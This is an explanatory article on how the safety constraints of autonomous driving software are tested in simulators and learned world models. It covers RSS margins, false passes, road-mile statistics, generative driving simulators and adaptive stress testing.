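# Testing the safety constraints of autonomous driving software in learned world models

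## What does it mean to test a driving safety constraint in simulation?

Companies that build self-driving cars do much of their safety testing in simulation. A simulator computes a virtual road with its traffic, the driving software steers a virtual car along it, and another program checks whether the car broke a safety rule, for example by passing too close to a pedestrian. Engineers have traditionally written these simulators by hand, but developers increasingly train them on recorded driving instead. A simulator trained this way, called a learned world model, predicts how the scene will change based on the scene's past and the car's actions. Either kind of simulator can be inaccurate, which is worrying when the virtual car drives safely but the real car would not have.

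An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes steering, braking, monitoring the surroundings and choosing manoeuvres in that task, but not choosing the destination. The stated conditions, called the system's operational design domain, are the places, weather, times of day and kinds of road for which its developer designed it. A robotaxi's domain might be certain city districts in any weather except heavy snow.

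The software under test controls one vehicle, called the ego vehicle. The policy is the software that maps observations to driving actions, and the planner is the part of the policy that chooses the trajectory. Many systems use a chain of separate modules. Perception identifies objects, localisation estimates where the car is, the planner chooses a trajectory, and a controller turns the trajectory into steering and braking commands. Other systems replace some or all of these modules with one learned mapping from camera images to driving commands.

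A scenario is the situation, or sequence of situations, in which the test places the ego vehicle. For example, the ego vehicle may be driving at 72 km/h on a motorway, behind a van, with a third car about to cut in between them. The Commission's regulation sorts scenarios into nominal ones (foreseeable, uneventful traffic), critical ones (rare or unexpected conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera) and failure ones (a component of the vehicle breaks).

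### Turning a rule into a number

A safety constraint is a condition that must hold throughout a drive. A program cannot check a constraint such as "keep a safe distance" until an engineer defines a safety margin, a number that is positive while the car meets the constraint and negative while the car breaks it.

The margin for distance to the nearest object is the gap between the outlines of the ego vehicle and the closest object, minus the smallest gap allowed. If a pedestrian is 1.5 metres away and the required gap is 1 metre, the margin is +0.5 metres. For the drivable area, the margin is the distance from the edge of the road to the closest corner of the car, counted as negative if that corner is over the edge.

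Time to collision takes speed into account. It is the time left before two road users collide if neither changes speed. For one car following another at constant speeds, the European Commission has testers divide the distance between them by the speed at which the gap is closing, so 30 metres closing at 10 m/s gives 3 seconds. For crossing paths, they divide the ego vehicle's distance to the other road user's line of travel by the ego vehicle's speed. Subtracting a required minimum, perhaps 2 seconds, gives a margin. However, the measure can miss danger when the gap isn't closing. If one car follows three metres behind another and both are doing 100 km/h, their time to collision is infinite, but light braking by the front car could cause a crash.

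Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) fills that hole by allowing for the braking that has not happened yet. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, as a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care. A careful driver allows for the reasonable mistakes of others but not for every conceivable one, since on a busy motorway nobody can rule out that the surrounding cars will all swerve inwards at once. RSS covers cut-ins, right of way and hidden pedestrians as well. Its simplest rule is the one against hitting the car in front, and it requires a gap of at least

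$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \,\right]_+$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time;
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time;
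- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least that the rear car must brake afterwards;
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car;
- $[x]_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise.

The formula describes a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the assumption allows and travels $v_f^2/2a_{\text{max,brake}}$ before it stops. The rear car speeds up for its whole response time, which gives the two terms with $\rho$ and $\rho^2$. It then brakes as gently as the rule permits, which gives the large fraction. Because the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, the gap keeps shrinking from the moment their speeds are equal until both stand still. It is therefore enough to check that there is a gap at the start and at standstill.

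For example, if both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of half a second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one, the terms are 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, and the safe gap is about 40 metres. If the rear car had to expect the front car to stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the gap would grow to about 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues see this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness: assuming that the front car can brake harder covers more of what can happen on the road, but makes the rear car drive so defensively that it holds up traffic. They want regulators to choose the values.

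RSS also comes with a proof. If the rear car responds to every unsafe gap by braking at least at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ once its response time is over, it never hits the front car, provided the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of this result for motion along the lane, machine-checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and a way to compile the verified model into Python code that can run in a simulator. Both proofs are about a mathematical model of two cars, so they do not cover a real ADS that misjudges the distance to the van, or a real van that brakes harder than the assumed limit.

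### From a margin to a verdict

The RSS margin at time $t$ is the actual gap minus $d_{\min}$ at that moment. Whatever the constraint, a test has to boil down a whole drive of such values to one, and since the constraint must hold throughout, the natural choice is the worst moment:

$$M = \min_{0 \le t \le T} m(t)$$

Here $m(t)$ is the margin at time $t$ and $T$ is the length of the drive. The test's verdict is a pass if $M$ is zero or more and a fail if $M$ is negative. An average margin would not work, because ten safe minutes would outweigh the half second in which the car clipped a cyclist.

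Software testers use the same construction under other names. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested lane-keeping software on generated roads. They measured the car's largest distance from the centre line on each drive, and an "oracle" function marked the drive as failed if that distance exceeded a threshold. The threshold minus the largest distance is the minimum margin $M$.

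A negative $M$ does not always mean that the ego vehicle drove badly. When another car cuts in closely, the RSS gap becomes unsafe through no fault of the ego vehicle. Under RSS, this is a dangerous situation, and the ego vehicle must respond by braking in time. A test that fails every drive with too short a gap will fail the policy for other drivers' lane changes. A test that checks for the proper response is fairer but harder to write. Whether a drive passes therefore depends partly on which constraint is chosen.

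### When the verdict meets the road

Suppose the same policy meets the same situation once in the simulator and once on a real road, with minimum margins $M_{\text{sim}}$ and $M_{\text{road}}$. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Road: constraint holds ($M_{\text{road}} \ge 0$) | Road: constraint broken ($M_{\text{road}} < 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator: pass** ($M_{\text{sim}} \ge 0$) | True pass | False pass |
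| **Simulator: fail** ($M_{\text{sim}} < 0$) | False alarm | True failure |

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality, describes the same two errors. A simulator that is more benign than the road gives false confidence, and one that produces failures of its own leads engineers to look for defects that the car does not have. A false pass is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes some weeks of work, but somebody will usually notice it while looking for the bug. Nobody investigates a pass, so software that passed wrongly can reach the road with its defect undetected.

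Both errors are wrong verdicts, and a simulator can avoid them even if its graphics are crude. One with photographic images can still return the wrong verdict if its cars brake better than real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue more generally that narrowing a discrepancy between simulation and reality does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests will agree on which software passes.

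The verdict of a test can depend on the simulator. Sorokin and colleagues ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road, which had three bends, in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. A real version of that car on that road would either have stayed in the lane or not, so at least one simulator was wrong, and we cannot tell which from the simulations alone. Verdicts can also vary within one simulator, since repeated runs of an identical scenario sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Sorokin and colleagues therefore search for scenarios that fail in several simulators at once, assuming that such failures are real defects. This is a sensible way to filter out false alarms, but it does little about false passes, because the search does not look for roads on which the car wrongly passes in every simulator.

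### Why road miles cannot settle the matter

Driving real cars on real roads and counting the crashes avoids relying on a simulator that can be wrong, but deaths are so rare per mile that this method needs a lot of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, a failure rate of $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. The chance of getting through a mile without one is $R = 1 - F$, and if all miles are alike and independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them is $R^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that a car is at least this safe, the tester needs enough clean miles that a car with exactly the human rate would have had only a $1 - C$ chance of managing them. That gives $C = 1 - R^n$, and so

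$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx \frac{-2.996}{-1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year and would need about twelve and a half years. And this is the lower bound, for a car that never has a fatal crash. To estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, the tester would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which is 400 years of driving for the same fleet.

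The result applies to deaths, which makes it narrower than people sometimes suggest. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives a requirement of only about 3.9 million injury-free miles. Fleets have also grown. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of December 2025. If none of those miles had included a fatal crash, they would put an upper bound on the fatality rate of about 1.8 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, which is still above the human rate but no longer vastly above it. Such miles cannot be used to approve a car before it goes on public roads, because the company has to drive it there to collect them.

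Software updates make it harder to demonstrate safety by counting miles driven. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that changing a line of planning code may introduce a new failure, so strictly speaking the count has to restart. They also want autonomous cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, at one death per billion hours, and estimate that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles. But 95% confidence would require about 90 billion miles without a death. At 30 miles per hour, 30 billion miles takes a billion hours, and a car with exactly the target rate would have about a 37% chance of driving that far without a death. The formula also gives miles on empty roads the same weight as miles in dense traffic.

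Simulated driving costs less than road testing and injures nobody, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving. In their example, engineers check a simulator against reality for one policy and find that the two accident rates agree almost perfectly. The company then ships a new policy which, with probability one in a hundred million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The simulator may not model how people react to that action, because the old policy never took it, so it misses the new danger. The example shows that accuracy for one policy doesn't guarantee accuracy for the next. A simulator may still be useful for situations and actions that somebody has checked, and most simulated tests need only that, not an accurate accident rate over all driving. UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers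 to make sure that their testing meets credibility criteria, as The Korea Herald reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

In an open-loop test, the software receives a fixed recording, and its outputs have no effect on what comes next. The tester compares each output with a reference, usually what the human driver did, and reports an average error. Such tests are quick and repeatable, but they provide little evidence about whether the software meets a safety constraint, because its outputs never move the car. A one-degree steering error is scored as one degree at every frame, and the score doesn't reflect how far off course the car would drift if the error continued.

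In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it observes next. The same one-degree error moves the car slightly towards the kerb, the next camera image is taken from there, and the policy either corrects itself or drifts further. The drive's minimum margin therefore results from the policy's own actions, which is true only in closed-loop testing. This matters in practice because offline and online evaluation can identify different inputs as causing failures, according to studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed.

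Log replay is only partly interactive. The ego vehicle moves freely, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what it does. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive through it, causing a false alarm. The test may also return a false pass. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the original car merge, the replayed driver will make the same room for a policy that merges far more aggressively.

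Hand-built simulators such as CARLA and BeamNG let the other road users react. Engineers write the roads, the vehicle physics and the rules by which virtual drivers and pedestrians behave, so a tester can stage and repeat a dangerous scenario at will. But the traffic behaves only in ways the engineers thought to program.

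## How does a learned world model simulate driving?

In a learned world model, unlike in log replay, simulated drivers can respond to what the ego vehicle does. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), an article about the Chinese robotaxi operator Baidu, gives the example of an update that makes the policy change lanes a second earlier. A model that has learned from thousands of drives how people respond to lane changes can simulate the surrounding cars responding to the earlier lane change.

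### One turn of the loop

NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, describes a complete closed loop in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). The loop connects the policy to AlpaSim, a program that keeps track of where everything in the scene is, and to OmniDreams, a world model that generates camera images. Each turn goes as follows:

1. The policy looks at the latest camera images and returns the trajectory it wants to drive.
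2. AlpaSim moves the ego vehicle accordingly and updates its record of the scene.
3. The software draws a bare sketch of the scene as each camera would see it from the new position, with lines for lanes and kerbs and a box for every vehicle and pedestrian.
4. OmniDreams generates the next images from this sketch, a text description of the weather and light, and the images it generated just before.
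5. The policy receives the new images, and the next turn begins.

The one-camera version of OmniDreams generates eight images per turn, and the four-camera version generates sixteen. At 30 images per second, a turn covers about 0.27 or 0.53 seconds of driving, and the simulated car's path has to be fixed before the turn starts. A car at 20 m/s travels more than ten metres in 0.53 seconds. If a child steps into the road in the second image, the simulated car can't react until the next turn, although a real car could react sooner.

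In mathematical terms, the world model has to learn a probability distribution. Adapted to one step of a driving simulator, the formula that Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* is

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\; a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the ego vehicle's action, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. An observation can be a set of camera images, a lidar scan (distances measured by laser) or just a list of where everybody is. The model needs a distribution because the past doesn't settle the future. A driver waiting at a side road may pull out or may not, and the simulator picks one of these futures at random, in proportion to its probability.

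If $\pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a_t$, the probability of a whole rollout of $T$ steps is

$$p(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)\; p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\, a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

The $\pi$ terms come from the real driving software, and the $p_\theta$ terms are the model's predictions. After the first step, both the policy and the model work from observations that the model generated. The minimum margin $M_{\text{sim}}$ also becomes random, even if the policy is deterministic, so one passing rollout is weak evidence of safety.

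### What training rewards

Developers fit the distribution by having the model predict parts of recorded drives and correcting its errors. They mostly use one of two objectives.

Next-token prediction is the method behind chatbots. Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA-1*, applied it to driving at the British company Wayve. They turned video, text and actions into one long sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. A word or part of a word can be a token, and so can a typical patch of an image. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training minimises

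$$L = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the token that really came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50% incurs a loss of 0.69 for it, and one that gave it 1% incurs 4.6. To simulate, the model draws one token after another, and a decoder turns them back into images.

Diffusion starts from noise instead. During training, the developer mixes random noise into a recorded clip and the network learns to take it out again. OmniDreams uses a variant called flow matching. If $x$ is the clip in compressed form, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, the network sees the mixture $x_s = (1-s)\,x + s\,\varepsilon$ and has to predict the difference $\varepsilon - x$:

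$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert u_\theta(x_s, s; c) - (\varepsilon - x) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $u_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $c$ is the rest of its input, such as earlier images, the sketch of the scene and the text. If a number in the clip is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the half-and-half mixture is 0.2 and the correct prediction is −1.2. Subtracting half of −1.2 from 0.2 recovers the original 0.8. To generate a scene that nobody recorded, the model starts from pure noise and uses its own predictions to turn it into a clean image in several steps. NVIDIA reduced this to two steps for OmniDreams, which is a large part of why it can run in real time.

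Both objectives reward a model for resembling the recordings. Neither gives special weight to the things a safety constraint depends on, such as the gap between a bumper and a pedestrian, which takes up very little of an image. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) measured a similar imbalance in a model that predicts which small blocks of space around the car will be occupied. Most occupied blocks belong to static things. When every block counted equally in training, the overlap between predicted and actual occupancy (1 is perfect) was 0.85 for static things but only 0.58 for moving ones. Giving extra weight to places where the occupancy changes raised the score for moving things to 0.71 without lowering the score for static ones.

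A model trained to continue real recordings also has to continue its own imperfect output in a rollout. To prepare OmniDreams for this, NVIDIA's engineers had it generate from its own earlier images during training and compared whole generated clips with real ones. Inconsistencies still built up when a rollout ran longer than the training clips, so they trained it again with a teacher model that could process longer clips. They report that it can now generate minutes of video without losing much quality.

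The model still has direct access to only a short stretch of the past: 24 images, or 0.8 seconds, in the one-camera version. A van that disappears behind a lorry for two seconds could therefore look different when it reappears, although the sketch will still put it in the right place.

### Three families of simulator

Learned simulators differ in what they predict, and this affects which parts of the driving software they can test and how they go wrong.

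| Family | What it computes | What the policy receives | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-behaviour model | How other road users move | Positions of boxes on a map | Drivers who react as no person would |
| Reconstruction simulator | How a recorded scene looks from a new viewpoint | Camera or lidar data | Smears and gaps away from the recorded route; traffic that doesn't react |
| Generative sensor model | New camera or lidar data | Camera or lidar data | Objects that change or vanish; actions with the wrong effect |

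Developers combine them. A traffic-behaviour model can decide where the cars go while one of the other two produces the images.

### Moving the traffic as boxes

A traffic-behaviour model represents each road user as a box on a map. Two early examples are from 2021. TrafficSim, by Suo and colleagues, sampled all road users' plans jointly, so that two cars would be less likely to try to enter the same gap. NVIDIA's PredictionNet forecast the motion of every road user, including the ego vehicle, from a top-down image of the road.

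In AutoWorld, the state of each road user is its position, speed and heading, and its action is an acceleration and a rate of turning. The model gets one or two seconds of history, the map and the traffic lights, and predicts the next eight seconds. It revises the prediction once per simulated second, so a simulated driver may take up to a second to react when the ego vehicle brakes. Several other current models represent movement as tokens and predict the next token, much as GAIA-1 does with images.

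Waymo's Open Sim Agents benchmark scores how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic in its motion, interactions and use of the road. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues list nine recent models, with overall scores from 0.773 to 0.787. AutoWorld ranks first with 0.7865 and the runner-up has 0.7864, so the benchmark hardly separates the best models any more.

AutoWorld differs from other models by giving simulated drivers some of what real drivers see. A driver approaching a blind junction slows down because a wall blocks the view, but a recording made of boxes shows the driver slowing without showing the wall. AutoWorld therefore predicts future occupancy from raw lidar scans, then generates movements to fit it. On nuPlan, a public set of recorded drives, its collision rate was 8.1%, against 23.9% for the next-best model. In scenes where many road users were hidden from the ego vehicle's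 sensors, its rate was 14.6%, about 36 percentage points below that of Nexus, an earlier model.

In those tests the model drove every car, including the ego vehicle. A safety test puts separate software in the ego vehicle, and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tried that as well. The rate of collisions between the ego vehicle and the simulated traffic was 10.5% with a rule-based planner and 13.1% with a learned one, compared with 34.5% and 38.3% for Nexus. This is a big improvement, but crashes in real traffic are far rarer than one in every ten eight-second scenes. The planners may have caused some of the collisions, but a tester who blamed the planner for all of them would probably get many false alarms.

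Simulated drivers can also be too accommodating, which lets unsafe software pass the test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' concern about how people react to a new policy applies here. Lou Tiancheng, chief technology officer of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, says in KrASIA that this concern applies even if the automated car drives better than a person, because recordings of human driving only show how people respond to other people.

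A model that represents road users as boxes can test the planner but not perception. It gives the planner the exact position of every pedestrian, so the test can't show whether the software would fail to detect one in the dark.

### Re-rendering a recorded drive

Testing perception as well requires the simulator to produce sensor data. A reconstruction simulator does this by building a three-dimensional copy of a recorded scene and rendering it from the ego vehicle's current position in the simulation.

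There are two main ways to build the copy. A neural radiance field is a network that returns a colour and a density for any point in space. Gaussian splatting uses a very large number of small, translucent blobs instead, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity, and is usually faster to render. Both compute the colour of a pixel by following the line of sight away from the camera:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

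where $c_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the colour and opacity of the $i$-th point or blob on the line. The product is the share of light that gets past everything in front. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.9, everything behind it contributes only 10% of the pixel's colour. Training adjusts the network or the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

That comparison is only possible where there was a camera, so nothing constrains the surfaces that no camera saw. If the original car passed a parked van on the right and the policy passes it on the left, the simulator has to show a side of the van for which it has no data. Waymo says Gaussian splats have "visual breakdowns" when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one. Waymo has an interest in saying this because it is promoting an alternative, but NVIDIA, which offers both kinds of simulator, describes the same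 limit.

NVIDIA's reconstruction software, NuRec, uses Gaussian splatting to supply AlpaSim with camera images, according to Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES*. NVIDIA states that AlpaSim initially came with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each, which adds up to about five hours of driving. Testers can run any number of policies in these scenes, but always on the same streets.

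The main advantage of reconstruction is that it copies a real scene. The signs, shadows and parked cars are where the recording vehicle found them, and a building looks the same each time the car returns to it. But a reconstruction doesn't model how people behave. Other road users repeat their recorded paths, even when the simulated car takes a different one, unless a tester or a traffic-behaviour model supplies new paths. NVIDIA plans to add one such model, CAT-K, to AlpaSim.

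### Generating new sensor data

A generative sensor model produces images of places and events that may never have existed. Wayve (2023) trained GAIA-1, an early model of this kind for driving, on about 4,700 hours of driving in the UK and gave it 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) switched from tokens to diffusion on compressed video, generated several camera views at once, and added scenes from the United States and Germany. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025, with 15 billion parameters and ten times as much pre-training data as GAIA-2.

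Researchers have also published models of this kind. *World Models* (2026), a survey, credits Vista with showing that a single video model can handle varied driving conditions. Epona generates images one after another, like GAIA-1, but uses diffusion to make each one. OmniDreams was trained on about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries.

The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, gets much of its knowledge from outside driving. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that turns descriptions into interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it has information about things no Waymo car has encountered. Waymo then trained the adapted model to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo's demonstrations simulate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an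 elephant, among other things.

These models can produce convincing videos that are wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that visual plausibility alone doesn't show that a model has captured the effects of actions. If the policy brakes a little too late, a poor model might still show the car stopping smoothly just short of the crossing, because most recorded approaches to a crossing end that way.

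The margin the car kept can also be hard to measure. With boxes, a tester can calculate the distance to a pedestrian directly. If a simulator outputs only video, another program has to estimate the distance from the generated images, and that program's errors add to those of the world model.

Realistic images do not guarantee realistic traffic either. NVIDIA calls OmniDreams a reactive environment, and its images respond to the policy at every step, but the boxes that mark where it draws other road users follow trajectories obtained in advance, for instance from a recording. In such a test, a lifelike lorry can drive straight through the ego vehicle, as in log replay.

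### Steering with actions, layouts and text

Testers need to control what a generative model produces, since a random street scene is rarely the one they want to test. The most important control is the ego vehicle's actions, which models handle differently. GAIA-1 treats each action as a token in its sequence, so the network has to learn from data how turning the wheel changes the view. AlpaSim uses a separate model of vehicle dynamics or trajectory-following to calculate where the car goes (*OpenLongTail*, 2026), and the image generator only has to draw the view from there. AlpaSim's approach seems safer to me for testing constraints that depend on braking, because engineers can check an ordinary vehicle model on a test track.

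Layout control sets the positions of lanes, signals and road users. OmniDreams receives the layout as the sketch described above, which a small network converts into extra inputs for the image generator. Waymo's engineers can place road users where they like and alter the road itself. In a traffic-behaviour model, a tester can instead push the predicted movements towards a chosen outcome. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered one simulated car towards a collision with the ego vehicle, which happened in 41.8% of cases, while the rate of unintended collisions stayed at 7%.

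The image generator may not follow the layout exactly. If it leaves out a pedestrian in the layout, the policy drives on through a crossing that looks empty, and the checking program, which works from the boxes, reports a collision, which is a false alarm. If it makes a dim figure in a dark coat bright and easy to see, the result may be a false pass.

Text controls the weather, the time of day and other aspects of a scene's appearance, but not its geometry. To teach OmniDreams to connect words with images, NVIDIA had a vision-language model write captions of about 40, 80 and 200 words for the training clips. AlpaSim computes the car's motion separately, so asking for snow will whiten the road without making it slippery, unless someone also changes the vehicle model. Without that change, a policy could pass a snow test with the car braking as it would on a dry road.

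Waymo's model can also convert ordinary dashcam or phone videos into simulated camera and lidar data that shows the scene as Waymo's own sensors would have recorded it.

### What developers do with these models, and what they have shown

Developers use learned simulators both to test driving software and to train it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls large-scale closed-loop simulation critical because surrounding traffic "will react naturally" when Waymo's car swerves or brakes. Waymo adds that such simulation allows for reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* lists NuRec for reconstruction, Cosmos models for new variations of weather and rare events, and AlpaSim for closed-loop tests. NVIDIA also describes AlpaGym, which trains policies on AlpaSim rollouts.

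Baidu presented its own model, Apollo World, in November 2026. According to *用 AI 教 AI 开车，百度 Apollo World 世界模型亮相*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, the other road users in Apollo World are AI agents that make their own decisions, and the simulated car can drive a complete passenger trip across a virtual city. Baidu also proposed criteria for judging any world model. At a minimum, the simulated future must follow from the past and respond to actions. Better models are also physically accurate, stay stable over long runs and respond in real time. Baidu's criterion for physical accuracy includes whether skills learned in the simulator still work on the road.

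These companies have published very different amounts of evidence. NVIDIA has released the code and the trained model for OmniDreams, so outsiders can run their own checks. It also set aside 5,000 clips for evaluation, chosen to include cyclists, bad weather, tunnels and accident scenes. NVIDIA reports that a driving policy built from OmniDreams had a collision rate of 4.2%, against 6.9% for a policy about five times its size. This suggests that OmniDreams has learned something useful about driving, but it doesn't show whether tests run in OmniDreams give correct results. Rear collisions made up 5.3 percentage points of the larger policy's 6.9%, as I would expect if the cars behind were following recorded paths and couldn't brake.

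Wayve makes the most important claim for safety testing, which is that early studies found simulated tests in GAIA-3 to "closely mirror" real-world results. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports this claim and a fivefold fall in the rate at which synthetic tests had to be rejected. The article doesn't describe the studies or give a correlation figure, so it is hard to know how closely the results match. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project to validate such models for safety evaluation, which could supply the missing numbers.

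Waymo's announcement includes videos but no benchmark, error figure or independent evaluation. The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* reports that Baidu's Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, but this figure doesn't measure how accurate the simulation is.

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

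The developers nevertheless have a strong case for building these models. Baidu says that each new version of its software needs more than 700,000 km of road testing with a safety operator before it carries passengers, and Apollo World could simulate that distance in a week. Some situations are also too dangerous to stage with real people. Baidu's examples include a child darting across the road and a pedestrian falling over in the car's blind spot. Jamie Shotton, Wayve's chief scientist, similarly argues in Automotive World that GAIA-2 lets testers set up rare, safety-critical cases deliberately and run far more of them than they could on the road.

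Log replay and reconstruction both need a recording to start from, so they can't simulate situations for which no recording exists. A generative model can simulate these, as well as changes to drives that did happen. For example, it can be used to test whether Waymo's car could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way.

Passing a test in an invented scene is hard to interpret, though. If the simulated car steers safely around the elephant, its lidar must have detected the animal at some distance. The world model generated that distance, and Waymo's fleet has no recording of an elephant to check it against.

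## How are dangerous scenarios and failure rates found with a learned simulator?

A learned simulator can produce any number of drives, but most will be uneventful, as most real drives are. Testers therefore need ways to find the drives in which the policy breaks a safety constraint, so that engineers can fix the cause. They also need to estimate how often such failures would happen in ordinary traffic.

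The simplest method does both jobs at once: run the traffic model as it is and count the failures. If $P_f$ is the probability that a rollout breaks the constraint, and the tester accepts a relative error of $\varepsilon$, this takes about

$$N \approx \frac{1}{P_f\,\varepsilon^2}$$

rollouts, according to O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. For a failure that occurs once in a million rollouts and an error of 20%, $N$ is 25 million. Kalra and Paddock ran into the same problem with road miles. Simulated drives are cheaper, but 25 million of them for every software update is still a lot, especially if the simulator has to generate camera images.

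### Searching for the likeliest crash

In adaptive stress testing, a search agent controls the other road users and tries to make the ego vehicle fail. The agent receives a penalty for every unlikely movement, so it looks for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars.

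In Koren and colleagues' experiment, a virtual car approached a pedestrian crossing. At every step, the agent chose how the pedestrians accelerated and how wrong the car's sensor readings were. It then received the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian} \\ -10000 - 1000\,d & \text{if time runs out without a collision} \\ -\ln(1 + D) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

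where $d$ is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and $D$ measures how far the agent's choice was from what the pedestrian model expects, in standard deviations. A pedestrian who moves exactly as expected costs the agent nothing, and a movement three standard deviations away costs 1.39. The penalty for failing to cause a collision is so large that the agent first learns to cause one and then looks for a more natural way to do it.

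The agent caused collisions in all three scenarios Koren and colleagues tried. In one, the pedestrian kept walking, and the car reacted too late because its software ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped into the road. The remedy for this defect is to track people on the kerb as well. In the other two scenarios, the agent steered a pedestrian into the car, so the engineers learned nothing about the software from those collisions. Koren and colleagues suggest searching only for collisions that are the car's fault, which would require a formal definition of blame such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

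Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the original method tends to produce unavoidable crashes and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and got a wider range of failures. *Dynasto* (2026) goes further by rewarding its adversary only for failures that satisfy formal rules about safe distances and the timing of events, which exclude crashes caused by absurdly aggressive driving. A second search then varies the starting positions and speeds, and a final step groups the failures into types so that engineers don't investigate the same bug repeatedly. For software updates, Lee describes a variant that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another.

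In such a search, a learned traffic model can use the scene to estimate how likely a movement is. For example, it can treat a cyclist's swerve as likely next to a parked van and unlikely on an empty road. Koren and colleagues instead set their pedestrian model by hand, so that a pedestrian on average keeps going at the same speed and deviations follow a bell curve whatever the surroundings. With a learned model, the search depends on how accurate the estimated probabilities are, and an agent that looks for collisions may also find ones caused by faults in the simulator rather than in the driving.

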